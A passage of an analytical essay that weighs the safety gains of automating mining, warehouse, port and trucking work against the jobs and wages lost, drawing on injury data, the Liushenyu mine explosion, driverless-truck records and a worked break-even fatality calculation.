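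The system also depends on its data link. A truck that loses contact is supposed to stop, which is usually safe but can leave a vehicle weighing hundreds of tons standing in a road. In 2019 one driverless truck hit another at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine, also in Western Australia. Press reports blamed a Wi-Fi outage, but the company denied that the autonomous system had failed. Even short delays matter where machines work close together. Driverless trucks at the East Open-pit Mine in Shanxi, China's main coal province, slow down near the shovels because signals may lag, according to a manager cited in *Smart technology makes coal mining safer and more efficient in Shanxi* (Zhu and Chen, 2025).

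The figure that supporters of driverless trucks cite most often also comes from Jimblebar, where BHP has said that the rate of incidents involving its heavy vehicles fell by more than 90 percent in the four years after the trucks arrived. A fall that large is unlikely to be pure chance, but the figure is a company's own before-and-after comparison at one site. It doesn't show what would have happened if BHP had kept the drivers and improved the roads, or how much of the fall came from events that rarely hurt anybody. It also can't establish a fall in deaths, which are too rare at a single mine for four years of records to show a change. Deaths may not fall by the same percentage as incidents, since milder injuries and deaths moved in opposite directions in the study of American robots by Ang and colleagues.

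South Africa requires mining vehicles to have collision avoidance systems, which alert the driver or brake the truck. This cheaper option keeps drivers in their jobs, but NIOSH notes that the systems had undergone little validation testing. They also protect drivers less when a truck rolls over without hitting anything.

### Jobs in Western Australia

Rio Tinto, BHP and Fortescue, which run most of Western Australia's iron ore mines, say they retrained drivers for other roles, such as controlling or maintaining the fleet. Independent evidence is consistent with this but can't prove it. State government counts put mining employment at well over 100,000, higher than when the first driverless fleets started work. The research firm GlobalData counted about 700 driverless trucks in Australia in 2022, most of them in Western Australia. A truck that runs day and night needs at least four drivers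 to cover shifts and days off, so these trucks replace roughly 2,800 driving jobs. That is under 3 percent of the state's mining workforce, and hiring during an iron ore boom could easily hide a loss of that size in the employment total.

The total also doesn't show how many drivers moved to other jobs and how many were never hired. Testing the companies' account of redeployment would require following individual drivers, as Sullivan and von Wachter did with displaced workers in Pennsylvania, and that evidence is lacking for Western Australia. Lower hiring affects people seeking a first job in the industry. Driving a haul truck has been a well-paid way into mining for people without a trade qualification. In a 2019 study of Indigenous employment in Australian mines, Holcombe and Kemp warned that automation threatens the entry-level jobs, including truck driving, on which many Indigenous workers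 depend. Mining companies promised such jobs to some communities in return for access to their land, so the loss affects those communities as well as individual applicants.

The expansion of the mines reduced the effect on jobs. A company that opens a new pit can offer displaced drivers work there, but an isolated mine with a fixed output, like the one with 100 drivers, has fewer other jobs for them.

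### China's policy of replacing people with machines

China's safety policy explicitly aims to remove workers from mines. In 2015 the country's work safety chief said he hoped that one day mostly robots would work in its coal mines, according to World Coal's *China claims coal mine deaths down to record low*. The government launched a campaign that year with the slogan "mechanization replaces people, automation reduces people." Some local plans set numerical targets. In Huainan, a coal city in eastern China, the Emergency Management Bureau's *关于提升煤矿领域本质安全水平的工作方案* (2025) calls for at least 10 percent fewer people underground by the end of 2026 than at the start of 2024.

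Most of the investment goes into coal faces, where miners cut the coal. On a modern longwall face, a cutting machine runs back and forth along a wall of coal, often more than 200 meters long, while hydraulic supports hold up the roof. On an automated face, the supports move forward by themselves and operators watch cameras from a control room. By November 2025 China had 1,806 such "intelligent" faces at 907 mines, with labor productivity up by an average of 20 percent, according to Sxcoal's *China's coal mining smart transformation still in early stage*. If output stayed the same, that increase would mean about 17 percent fewer workers. These mines accounted for more than half of the country's coal capacity, but many of the systems still can't analyze conditions and make decisions on their own.

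Figures for individual mines are patchy. At Tashan, a Shanxi mine with a capacity of 25 million tons a year, automation cut the workforce by 108, a manager told Zhu and Chen. The reports on Tashan don't cover what happened to those workers. At Huangling No. 1 mine in neighboring Shaanxi, one of the first to run a coal face by remote control, the crew on the face fell from around ten people per shift to one or two. The payroll doesn't necessarily shrink as much as the face crew, because some of the miners move to the control room.

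China's official death rate was 0.054 per million tons in 2024, which implies about 258 deaths. American coal mines had 11 deaths that year, according to MSHA, or 0.023 per million metric tons, less than half the Chinese rate. Per worker, however, American mines appear to have been more dangerous that year. According to ABC News' *China investigates mine-safety official for corruption after deadly gas explosion* (2026), Shanxi has about 800,000 mine workers and produces 1.3 billion tons. At the same output per worker, the whole country would need about 2.9 million workers, which implies an official Chinese rate of about 9 deaths per 100,000 workers. The American rate was 17.4 in 2024 and 8.5 in 2025, when five miners died. Chinese mines employ several times as many people per ton, so the same number of deaths per ton means a much lower risk for each worker.

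If the official figures are right, China now averts about one death per year for every 11,000 average mining jobs it removes. Jobs at the coal face are more dangerous than average, so automating those should avert more deaths per job removed. But as mines become safer, for any reason, more jobs must be removed to avert each death.

### The Liushenyu explosion

On May 22, 2026, gas exploded at the Liushenyu coal mine in Shanxi. State television first reported 90 deaths, and officials then lowered the figure to 82 (Fortune, 2026). Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Weak safety may have led to mine blast*, give the same death toll, with two missing and 128 injured. Chen and Woo, in a wire report, called it China's deadliest mining accident since 2009, when an explosion killed 108 people.

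The confusion over the toll came from the mine's records. A board at the entrance listed 124 people underground, but there were 247, of whom 103 carried no locator card, which lets managers track miners. Xinhua's *山西又一干部涉82死矿难被查* (2026) described two sets of maps and two monitoring systems, one for inspectors and one for actual production. Workers hid unauthorized coal faces behind doors disguised as rock, and the company did not report the coal from those faces or pay tax on it. Regulators had fined the company in 2025 for a hidden face, but it continued. Many of the miners worked for outside contractors paid by the ton or by the meter of tunnel. Miners told Caixin that colleagues ignored gas alarms or covered the sensors, according to *Deadly Mine Blast Exposes Hidden Operations in China’s Coal Sector* (2026).

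The immediate cause was therefore a gas explosion in a mine already on a national list of disaster-prone sites. Illegal production explains why so many people were exposed to the blast. The early findings don't establish what ignited the gas. The State Council, China's cabinet, opened an inquiry on May 27, according to Beijing News' *国务院成立山西留神峪煤矿“5·22”特别重大瓦斯爆炸事故调查组* (2026).

The disaster is partly an argument for automation, since an explosion at a coal face with no miners can happen without killing anyone there. But firms that would hide a coal face are the least likely to install expensive, traceable equipment on it. Liushenyu already had gas sensors and locator cards, which failed because people had a financial reason to defeat them. Mining experts quoted by Yang and Zhu agreed that intelligent systems make mines safer but cannot replace strict management.

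### Why Chinese mines became safer

China's coal mines killed an average of 7,619 people a year between 1996 and 2000, according to Eco-Business' *China cites rise in coal deaths despite drive to cut output*. By 2018 the official toll was 333. The death rate fell from 5.07 per million tons in 2001 to 0.106 in 2017, according to *Characteristics of coal resources in China and statistical analysis and preventive measures*. Almost all of the decline therefore came before China began building intelligent mines in large numbers, around 2020. Ordinary mechanization at large mines probably contributed more than automation, but other changes were happening at the same time.

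Closing small mines was one of the most important reasons coal mining deaths fell. Suppose small mines produce 40 of every 100 tons at 6 deaths per million tons, and large mines produce the other 60 at 1 death per million. The average is 3. If the small mines close and the large ones take over their output, the average falls to 1, even though no mine is safer. The number of operating coal mines in China dropped from about 10,800 in 2015 to 5,300 in 2020, and the number of miners fell by more than 30 percent, according to *Influencing mechanism of coal miners' safety compliance*. In *Deaths from coal mine accidents in China fall to new low*, China Labour Bulletin, a workers' rights group then based in Hong Kong, attributes the fall in deaths far more to closures and weaker demand for coal than to new safety measures.

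The Conversation adds several other causes. More of the coal came from surface mines, especially in Inner Mongolia. The government forced companies to install equipment that removes gas from the seam, and high coal prices helped pay for it. The government also raised the compensation companies owe for each casualty, which gave managers a direct reason to prevent deaths.

The years since 2020 are a better test of automation, and the results are mixed. *Influencing mechanism of coal miners' safety compliance* gives a national rate of 0.054 deaths per million tons for 2020, the same as the official figure for 2024, with a low of 0.044 in between. Half a decade of heavy investment in intelligent mines had not clearly lowered the rate. But in Shanxi, which has more of these mines than any other province, the mine safety bureau reported that the death rate per ton fell by 73.7 percent between 2021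 and 2025, according to GMT8 Press' *During the "14th Five-Year Plan" period, Shanxi's coal production increased* (2026). Six months after that announcement, the bureau's director was under investigation for corruption. The 82 deaths at Liushenyu alone add about 0.063 per million tons to the province's rate for 2026, more than the national rate in 2024.

Unreported deaths make the recent figures even harder to interpret. In October 2026 a Shanxi court jailed 41 people over a series of mining accidents that killed 54 between 2006 and 2022. The convictions included failing to report accidents, according to Xinhua's *41 sentenced to jail for major mining accidents in north China* (2026). Underreporting on that scale could not explain a fall from thousands of deaths a year to hundreds, but it could easily distort a comparison between 0.044 and 0.054.

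Automation may well be preventing deaths without this showing in a national average, for example by offsetting the added danger of deeper mines. A good estimate would compare similar mines before and after they automated, controlling for inspections and mine size. On the evidence so far, closures, gas removal and stricter enforcement account for most of the safety improvement in China's mines, with a small and uncertain part due to automation.

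Closing mines instead of automating them also puts miners out of work. In 2005 more than 1,000 miners, mine owners and villagers in Guangdong province protested against closures that threatened their livelihoods, according to the CECC, a US government commission that monitors China. The province closed all of its coal mines anyway. A miner whose pit closes for safety reasons loses the same wage as one replaced by a machine, and he loses the control room job he might have found at an automated mine.

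## Warehouses, ports and trucks

A driverless haul truck eliminates the driver's job, but a warehouse robot usually leaves a person working beside it. In a traditional fulfillment center, a warehouse that ships online orders, workers walk miles each shift to collect items from shelves. In a robotic one, low wheeled machines carry the shelves to workers who stand at a station and pick out the items. These workers walk and lift less but pick much faster.

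Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2023), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, compared injuries at robotic and traditional Amazon fulfillment centers, using yearly records from 141 centers between 2016 and 2020. They classed an injury as severe if the worker missed days of work, as with a broken bone or a bad fall. Non-severe injuries, such as sprains and strains, might lead to lighter duties but no missed days. Robotic centers had 40 percent fewer severe injuries than traditional ones and 77 percent more non-severe injuries.

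These two figures aren't enough to determine whether the total number of injuries rose or fell. The total would fall only if severe cases made up more than about two-thirds of the injuries in traditional centers. But a plain count gives a strained wrist the same weight as a broken leg. Transport analysts use a scale that gives a moderate injury about 15 times the weight of a minor one. At that ratio, the robots reduce overall harm unless non-severe injuries outnumber severe ones by more than eight to one. The scale may overstate the robots' benefit, though, because a repetitive strain that lasts for years can harm a worker far more than a sprained finger.

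Burtch and colleagues attribute at least part of the rise in minor injuries to the pace of work. To test this, they compared robotic with traditional centers, busy periods such as Black Friday with ordinary ones, and sprains and strains with cuts and fractures. When orders surged, sprains and strains rose more in robotic centers than in traditional ones. Fixed differences between the buildings, such as location or age, can't easily explain a gap that widens in busy periods.

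*Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (George Mason University, 2025) also draws on thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. Those at robotic sites said the job was less exhausting, but some reported having to pick two to three times as fast as workers elsewhere. Some described burnout, and others said they "zone out."

American factories had the opposite pattern, with robots reducing the milder injuries but not the ones that led to time off. The warehouse result is closer to the one from Norway, where workers near new robots had more muscle and joint problems.

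Some of the shift may reflect how managers handle injured workers. If a robotic center has more light work to offer, a worker with a bad back could stay on the job there but be sent home from a traditional center. The same injury would then count as non-severe at the robotic center and severe at the traditional one. The surge in strains during busy periods suggests this isn't the whole explanation.

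### The dispute over Amazon's injury rates

Others who analyzed Amazon's records found that its robotic sites were more dangerous. Reveal, an investigative news organization, calculated that serious injuries were 50 percent more common at robotic warehouses from 2016 to 2019, according to Engadget. A coalition of unions put the 2019 rate at robotic sites at 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers, more than 54 percent higher than at other Amazon sites, according to OnLabor, a labor law blog.

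Much of the conflict comes from different definitions of a serious injury. Both of these counts include injuries that lead to time off or lighter duties, while Burtch and colleagues class light-duty cases as non-severe. Definitions probably can't explain the whole gap, because a 54 percent rise would fit their results only if traditional centers had about four light-duty cases for each case with time off. The rest may come from other differences between the sites, which a simple comparison of averages ignores.

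In December 2024 the Democratic staff of the US Senate HELP Committee published *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), the result of an 18-month investigation led by Senator Bernie Sanders. The report blames injuries at Amazon on the company's demand for speed. Its main statistic is that Amazon recorded 30 percent more injuries than the warehousing average in 2023, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Fosters Unsafe Warehouses, Sanders Investigation Finds* (2024).

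The Senate report's more informative evidence comes from Amazon's internal research. In 2020, Amazon's Project Soteria team studied two temporary pandemic policies, extra time off and a pause in disciplining workers who missed speed targets. The team found that both reduced the risk of injury and asked the company to keep them. Managers refused because of the possible effect on productivity, according to ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns*. If the account is right, some injuries in robotic warehouses result from speed targets that managers could lower while keeping the robots.

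Amazon called the report's premise flawed, arguing that if it were correct, injuries would have risen as the company's operations got faster. The company says its US rate of recorded injuries has fallen by more than a quarter since 2019, and its rate of injuries requiring time off work by about three-quarters. It also says both rates were lower at its robotic sites than at its other sites in 2022.

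The fall in Amazon's average injury rate over several years doesn't refute the claim that speed causes injuries, because Amazon also spent heavily on safety over that period, and the rate could have fallen further at a slower pace. A rate 30 percent above the industry average doesn't prove the claim either, since warehouses differ in what they handle and how carefully they report injuries. Project Soteria tested the effect of pace more directly, but outsiders have seen only the excerpts that the committee published.

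### Robots instead of new hires

Amazon announced its millionth robot in July 2025, up from about 750,000 two years earlier. In October 2025 The New York Times reported on internal documents in which the company's robotics team expected to avoid hiring more than 160,000 Americans by 2027, and more than 600,000 by 2033, while sales doubled. Amazon replied that the documents reflected one team's view and did not represent its overall hiring plans.

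Few of the people affected would be laid off, because warehouse turnover is high enough for Amazon to shrink its workforce just by hiring less.

Few deaths are at stake. People who move freight by hand had a fatality rate of 5.4 per 100,000 in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. At that rate, 600,000 workers would have about 32 deaths a year, or one for every 18,500 jobs. Injuries are a much larger part of the safety case for warehouse robots, so it matters a great deal whether the machines reduce them.

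### Who dies in truck crashes

Trucks kill far more people than warehouses do, and most of the dead are not truck drivers. In 2024, 5,340 people died in US crashes involving trucks over 10,000 pounds, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Large Trucks* (2026). Of these, 920 were in the trucks, 3,753 were in other vehicles, and the other 667 were mostly pedestrians and cyclists. The 4,420 people outside the trucks made up 83 percent of the deaths. Weight is the main reason. Among people killed in collisions between a truck and a passenger vehicle, 96 percent were in the passenger vehicle, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026).

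About 2.24 million Americans had jobs driving heavy trucks in 2024, at a median wage of $57,440, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Heavy and Tractor-trailer Truck Drivers*. The agency's census of work deaths recorded 798 among them, or about 36 per 100,000 jobs.

Heavy trucks (over 26,000 pounds) made up 69 percent of the large trucks in fatal crashes. Applying that share to third-party deaths gives about 3,050 deaths, or 136 per 100,000 driving jobs. By this rough estimate, the job is nearly four times as deadly to other people as to the driver. Adding drivers' own deaths brings the total to about 172 per 100,000 jobs, well above the rate for logging, the deadliest occupation for its own workers. The safety case for automating trucks therefore depends mostly on preventing deaths that a census of work deaths largely misses.

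Driverless trucks could not prevent all of these deaths, because in many crashes someone else made the mistake. Investigators in a federal study of crashes from 2001 to 2003 attributed the critical error to the truck's side in 44 percent of collisions between a truck and a passenger vehicle. NHTSA's data for 2024 are consistent with that. Only 4 percent of the truck drivers in fatal crashes were over the legal alcohol limit for ordinary drivers, compared with 25 percent of car drivers, and in about a fifth of fatal two-vehicle crashes, the other vehicle ran into the back of the truck. If driverless trucks prevented only 44 percent of the deaths, they would save about 60 third parties a year per 100,000 jobs, which is still more than the number of truck drivers killed.

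The gain is further limited because current driverless trucks mainly serve long highway routes, and IIHS counts 1,582 of the 5,340 deaths on interstates and freeways. Fewer jobs are at risk on these routes too. The sociologist Steve Viscelli estimated in 2018 that automation threatened about 294,000 long-distance driving jobs, a small part of the total.

The lives that driverless trucks could save should also be compared with those that safety equipment could save while keeping the driver. When regulators proposed requiring automatic emergency braking on heavy trucks in 2023, they estimated that it would save 155 lives a year. It would eliminate no jobs, but it would prevent only about 3 percent of deaths in heavy-truck crashes. Safety has not improved on its own either. IIHS calculates that the number of passenger-vehicle occupants killed in truck crashes per 100 million truck miles rose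 from 0.82 in 2009 to 1.00 in 2024.

### What driverless trucks have shown so far

Aurora, a Pittsburgh company, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the cab at the request of the truck's manufacturer. According to *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026), Aurora's trucks had driven 440,000 miles autonomously by June 2026, and the carrier Hirschbach had agreed to buy 500 vehicles equipped with its system. In July Aurora introduced second-generation trucks with cheaper hardware designed to last a million miles (Lockridge, 2026, *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*). Its production partner aims to reach a rate of 1,000 trucks a year by the end of 2026 (FleetOwner, 2026, *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight*).

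Its rival Kodiak, which already runs driverless trucks on private roads in the Texas oil fields, plans to start driverless highway service by the end of 2026. It says its safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe enough, is 93 percent complete, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026). That percentage measures progress on the company's own checklist, not how safely the trucks drive. Volvo and its partners have also launched service in Texas, according to FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026).

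None of this is enough to show whether driverless trucks kill fewer people. Fatal crashes are rare per mile, so a safe record over a short distance proves little. If trucks have fatal crashes at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of driving m miles without one is

e^(−λm)

A new system must drive about 3/λ miles without a crash before its developer can be 95 percent confident that it beats the average, because a system with the average crash rate, λ per mile, would have a 5 percent chance of driving that far without one. The table applies this formula to NHTSA's 2024 rates for all large trucks.

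| Type of crash | Trucks involved per 100 million miles | Crash-free miles needed | Crashes expected in 440,000 miles at the average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal | 1.58 | 190 million | 0.007 |
| Injury | 37 | 8 million | 0.16 |
| Any reported to police | 166 | 1.8 million | 0.73 |

An average human-driven fleet would have more than a 99 percent chance of covering Aurora's 440,000 miles without a fatal crash, and almost a 50 percent chance of covering them without any crash serious enough for a police report.

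The requirement is even higher for highway trucks, because highways are safer than other roads. According to NHTSA, a quarter of fatal truck crashes happen on interstates. If interstates carry about two-fifths of truck miles, the fatal crash rate there is about 1 per 100 million miles, and the developer needs 300 million crash-free miles.

A system is also unlikely to go that long without a fatal crash, so the comparison will have to allow for some. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that a system has half the average rate, its developer needs about 1.3 billion miles, or about 9 billion if the system is 20 percent safer than average. A fleet of 1,000 trucks that each cover 200,000 miles a year would take more than six years to drive the shorter distance and about 45 to drive the longer one.

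Researchers can get an answer much sooner from injury crashes, since 1,000 such trucks would cover 8 million miles in about two weeks. But a fall in injury crashes doesn't guarantee an equal fall in deaths. Evidence from cars is encouraging. Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million miles by Waymo's driverless taxis with human driving in the same cities and found about 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries. But those cars drive mostly on city streets, and a loaded truck at highway speed needs 20 to 40 percent more distance to stop than a car, according to IIHS.

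### Weighing driverless vehicles against lost wages

Groshen, Helper and colleagues (2018), in *Preparing U.S. Workers and Employers for an Autonomous Vehicle Future*, estimated that self-driving cars and trucks could eliminate 1.3 to 2.3 million jobs over 30 years. The average displaced worker would lose about $80,000 in lifetime income, for a total of $104 billion to $189 billion. The effect on unemployment would peak in the 2040s, when the rate would be about 0.1 percentage points higher.

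Groshen and colleagues started from four adoption scenarios, two for cars and two for trucks. In the slow trucking scenario, drivers work alongside driver-assistance systems for about 30 years before trucks drive themselves. With advice from industry experts, they set the share of jobs at risk in each occupation, including mechanics, insurance adjusters and traffic police. They used a federal survey of displaced workers to estimate how long people would be out of work, and research on mass layoffs to estimate lost earnings. A typical displaced worker had about 16 working years left.

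The estimate leaves out the jobs that driverless vehicles would create and the sales that local shops would lose when displaced drivers spend less. It also puts no value on earlier deaths among displaced workers, which the Pennsylvania evidence suggests could be as large a loss as the lost pay. But it may overstate layoffs. Groshen and colleagues expect about 100,000 lost jobs a year at the peak, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects about 237,600 openings a year for heavy-truck drivers alone, mostly to replace people who leave. Firms could avoid many layoffs by not replacing drivers who leave, though those drivers won't always be the ones whose routes are automated.

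A later summary, *Is a Driverless Future Also Jobless?* (Groshen, MacDuffie and colleagues, 2019), raised the range to $80,000 to $120,000 per worker and put the total at up to $300 billion if the layoffs came during a recession.

SAFE, the advocacy group that funded the work by Groshen and colleagues, weighed these losses against the benefits, which the researchers did not do. SAFE campaigns to reduce American dependence on oil and sees self-driving vehicles as one of the best ways to do it. Its report *America's Workforce and the Self-Driving Future* (2018) combined the wage estimates with a separate study of benefits by the economist David Montgomery. It put the benefits at $796 billion a year by 2050 and the wage losses at no more than $18 billion in any year. SAFE concluded that one year of benefits would far exceed the workers' losses over the whole transition.

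| Yearly benefit by 2050 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Fewer crashes, including quality of life | 503 |
| Travelers' time | 153 |
| Less congestion | 71 |
| Less oil use | 58 |
| Cheaper taxis | 10 |

(The items add up to slightly less than the total because of rounding.)

The comparison combines the automation of cars and trucks. Most of the benefits come from cars, which ordinary people drive unpaid, while most of the lost jobs are in trucking, as SAFE acknowledges. A country could have most of the benefits without automating trucks. Truck crashes cause about 14 percent of road deaths, so a proportional share of the crash savings would be about $68 billion a year. Truck drivers are much less likely to be drunk than car drivers, so automation may prevent a smaller share of their crashes. If that share were half as large, the savings would be $34 billion, about twice the largest yearly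 wage loss rather than 44 times. Cheaper freight would add to the benefits, but SAFE's total excludes it.

Automating trucks still looks worthwhile on those numbers, but the result now depends on assumptions about safety. SAFE assumed that automated vehicles would eliminate crashes caused by gross driver error and cause no new kinds of crash. It will be years before automated trucks have driven enough miles to test those assumptions.

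Driverless trucks have come into use since 2018, but in small numbers, which fits the forecast that few workers would lose jobs before 2030. A truck that runs day and night might replace two or three drivers, so 1,000 new trucks a year would replace 2,000 to 3,000, or about 1 percent of yearly openings for drivers. Drivers' pay has also risen. At the 2024 median, Groshen and colleagues' figure of 1.5 to 2 years' lost earnings comes to about $86,000 to $115,000 per worker. The value that the Department of Transportation puts on a prevented death has risen by about 40 percent since 2017.

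The change most likely to hurt drivers is in the jobs they would move to. Groshen and colleagues assumed that displaced workers would gradually do as well as everyone else, as in the past, though they warned that artificial intelligence might affect jobs differently from earlier technologies. Warehouse work, an obvious alternative to driving, is now highly exposed to robots as well.

### Rules that require a human driver

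Truck drivers' unions have asked legislators to require a person in the cab of automated trucks. California's legislature passed such a bill for trucks over 10,000 pounds in 2023 and another version in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. He argued that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles already had the authority to regulate the trucks. In 2024, Kentucky's legislature required a licensed driver in the heaviest automated trucks until the end of July 2026.

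California kept heavy driverless trucks off its roads until 2026, when new DMV rules allowed testing. The Teamsters, the main union for truck drivers, sued to have the rules repealed. Days later, in August, the state gave its first permits to Aurora and Kodiak, according to Popa (2026), in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*. The case and the tests are both going ahead, as Lockridge (2026) reported in *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*.

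One safety argument for keeping a human driver is that drivers do more than steer. They notice a smoking brake or a shifting load, and put out warning triangles after a breakdown. Federal rules require the triangles, and Aurora had to ask regulators for permission to use flashing lights on the cab instead. The other argument is that driverless trucks have a short record. When a company has driven 440,000 miles and needs hundreds of millions to show that its trucks are less deadly, a legislator can reasonably ask it to keep a human backup. Most of the people at risk from a mistake are in other cars and did not agree to the experiment.

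A human driver may be a weak backup, however, because people monitor a machine poorly when they rarely have to intervene. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona, while the operator who was supposed to be monitoring it was looking at a phone. Keeping a driver in the cab also gives up part of the safety gain, because the driver is still exposed to crashes.

The rule can also stop firms from buying the trucks. A driver's pay and benefits make up roughly two-fifths of the cost of running a truck, so a company that must still pay for a driver saves little. If driverless trucks would eventually halve the deaths on interstates and freeways, they would save about 790 lives a year once they carried all the freight on those roads, and each year of delay would lead to up to 790 more deaths. If they are no safer than human drivers, delay would cause no additional deaths.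 Kalra and Groves (2017), at the RAND Corporation, modeled this choice for self-driving vehicles in general. They found that allowing vehicles only slightly safer than human drivers usually saved more lives over time than waiting for nearly perfect ones, partly because the vehicles improved with use. Their result assumes that regulators can tell when a vehicle is slightly safer, which the data can't yet establish for trucks.

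Unions also want the rule because it protects jobs. That is a legitimate aim, but the rule is an expensive way to pursue it, because the company pays a full wage for someone to watch a machine and other road users may lose a safety gain. A temporary requirement, with an end date tied to injury crashes over tens of millions of miles, would address the safety concern at a lower cost. It would also give drivers and firms some years to adjust, though it would not preserve the jobs permanently.

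### The 2025 longshore contract

Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts won limits on automation through bargaining. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, represents about 47,000 workers at ports from Maine to Texas. It went on strike for three days in October 2024, and the employers agreed to raise wages by 62 percent over six years, from $39 to $63 an hour at the top of the basic scale. The two sides left automation for later and settled it in January 2025. Members approved the contract, which runs until September 2030, in February with nearly 99 percent of the vote.

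The contract continues an earlier ban on fully automated equipment, which works without any human involvement. If employers follow agreed staffing rules, they may introduce semi-automated cranes, which stack containers by themselves but need a person for some moves. According to press accounts, terminals must add a union job for each such crane. Employers had wanted more freedom to use these cranes because the cranes can move more containers on the same land. President-elect Donald Trump sided with the union in December 2024, saying the money saved was not worth the harm to workers.

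Safety played a small part in the dispute, although the docks are dangerous. NIOSH put the fatality rate at marine terminals at about 16 per 100,000 workers for 2011 to 2017, roughly five times the average for all workers. At that rate, 47,000 dockworkers would have seven or eight deaths a year. Even if full automation prevented all of them, it would avert one death a year for every 6,300 jobs, so lifting the ban would save few lives. The ban's main cost is financial, and it falls on shippers and consumers through higher handling charges or slower ports.

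The number of jobs the ban protects is less clear. Two 2022 studies of the same automated terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach disagree. One, by the Economic Roundtable with support from the West Coast dockworkers' union, found that automation had eliminated 572 full-time jobs a year. The other, commissioned by the employers, found that paid hours had grown more than twice as fast at these terminals as at the ports' other terminals. Both findings can be true if automation let the automated terminals attract cargo from their neighbors while using less labor per container. Some of the lost jobs would then be at the other terminals.

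The dockworkers could win these terms because a strike at a few dozen ports stops a large share of the country's trade and shippers can't easily go elsewhere. Truck drivers lack that leverage. Only 40 percent of heavy-truck drivers work for trucking companies, and 7 percent are self-employed, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The rest are spread across wholesalers, factories, builders and other employers. That helps explain why drivers look to legislatures and courts for protection that dockworkers can get from their employers.

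## Putting both sides into one calculation

A driver who loses his job at the mine loses pay and sheds a risk. Pricing the risk at the value of a statistical life (VSL) puts both in dollars:

change = new pay − old pay + VSL × fall in his yearly risk of death

At DOT's current VSL of $14.2 million, lowering the annual fatality rate by one death per 100,000 workers is worth $142 a year to each worker. NIOSH's figures imply a rate of about 16 per 100,000 for haul-truck drivers. A driver who moves to a job with the national average rate of 3.3 lowers their rate by 12.7, which is worth about $1,800 a year.

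Suppose a miner who loses his job to automation earned $60,000, and $1,800 of that was a full risk premium. A safe job that needs the same skills then pays $58,200, and he comes out even because the added safety is worth $1,800 to him. If the best job he can find pays $48,000, he is $10,200 a year worse off. In that case, the mine was paying him far more than he needed to accept the danger, perhaps because of a strong union, a profitable pit or skills that other employers don't want.

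In principle he could also gain $1,800 a year, if the mine paid nothing extra for danger and he found a safe job at $60,000. But then it is odd that he hadn't already left. Maybe he didn't know the risk, or maybe he couldn't get the safe job, in which case a layoff won't help him get it. Or maybe he minds danger less than most people do. Dangerous work probably attracts many people like that, so DOT's figure may overstate what the safety is worth to them. At Dupuy and Galichon's estimate of $6.3 million, his 12.7-point drop in risk is worth only about $800 a year.

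### Where the lost pay goes

The formula covers only the driver. To get a total for everyone, the analyst does a similar calculation for each party and adds the results. Suppose the driverless equipment costs the mine $45,000 a year for each driver it replaces. The owners save $60,000 in wages, so they gain $15,000. The table does not yet include safety.

| The driver's next year | Owners | Driver | Total |
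|---|---|---|---|
| New job at $60,000 | +$15,000 | 0 | +$15,000 |
| New job at $48,000 | +$15,000 | −$12,000 | +$3,000 |
| New job at $40,000, because his skills are no use there | +$15,000 | −$20,000 | −$5,000 |
| No job, with free time worth $20,000 | +$15,000 | −$40,000 | −$25,000 |

In the second row, the driver's $12,000 loss is a transfer to the owners, or to steel mills and their customers if competition forces the mine to cut its prices. In the last two rows, he loses more than the owners gain. The difference is a real loss because nobody receives it, and it comes from idle time or from skills that no longer produce anything. Ill health or early death after a layoff is a real loss too. Unemployment benefits move part of the loss from the driver to taxpayers without changing the total.

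Bartik's estimate that a lost job costs society 8 to 32 percent of its pay reflects the same distinction. The share is higher for older workers, well-paid jobs and places with high unemployment. These conditions fit a mine that lays off 100 people in a small town.

Double counting usually starts when an analyst mixes one party's account with the total. Three mistakes are easy to make in the second row:

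- Entering the owners' $15,000 and forgetting the driver, which overstates the gain by $12,000.
- Starting from the total of $3,000, which already includes the driver's loss, and subtracting his $12,000 again. Automation then appears to cost $9,000.
- Adding the value of averted deaths to the owners' savings alone. If the driver's pay included a risk premium, the owners' savings include the premium they no longer pay, so the safety gain goes in twice.

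The last mistake matters most for this subject because "wages saved plus lives saved" sounds like a complete list of benefits, when the sum is right only if it also counts the driver's lost pay. Arnold (1995), in *On the Relevance of Risk-Risk Analysis to Policy Evaluation*, a draft report for the EPA, gives the general reason. Wages and prices already reflect the risks workers accept for pay, but not the risks to people who never agreed to them. Arnold adds the usual qualification that this fails if workers don't know the risks.

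### The break-even fatality rate

The break-even fatality rate is the death rate at which the deaths averted by automating a job make up for the displaced workers' losses. It counts only the effects on workers, not the gains to owners and customers.

The loss comes mostly at once and the safety comes year by year, so the analyst first spreads the loss L over the n years for which drivers would otherwise have stayed in the trucks, at a discount rate r:

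yearly loss = L × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

A loss of $100,000 spread over 20 years at 3 percent is about $6,700 a year. Dividing that by $142 a point shows that the worker's risk must fall by about 47 points for him to break even. If his next job has the average rate of 3.3, the old one must have a rate of at least 51.

| Loss per displaced worker | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
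| $50,000 | 41 | 24 | 18 |
| $100,000 | 83 | 47 | 36 |
| $200,000 | 165 | 95 | 72 |
| $300,000 | 248 | 142 | 108 |

Loggers, at 110.4, are above most of these thresholds. Underground mining machine operators, at 35.6, are above the threshold for a $50,000 loss over 20 years but below the one for $100,000. Truck drivers, at 25.7, fall just below even the $50,000 threshold once the analyst subtracts the risk of an average new job. Haul-truck drivers are well below it.

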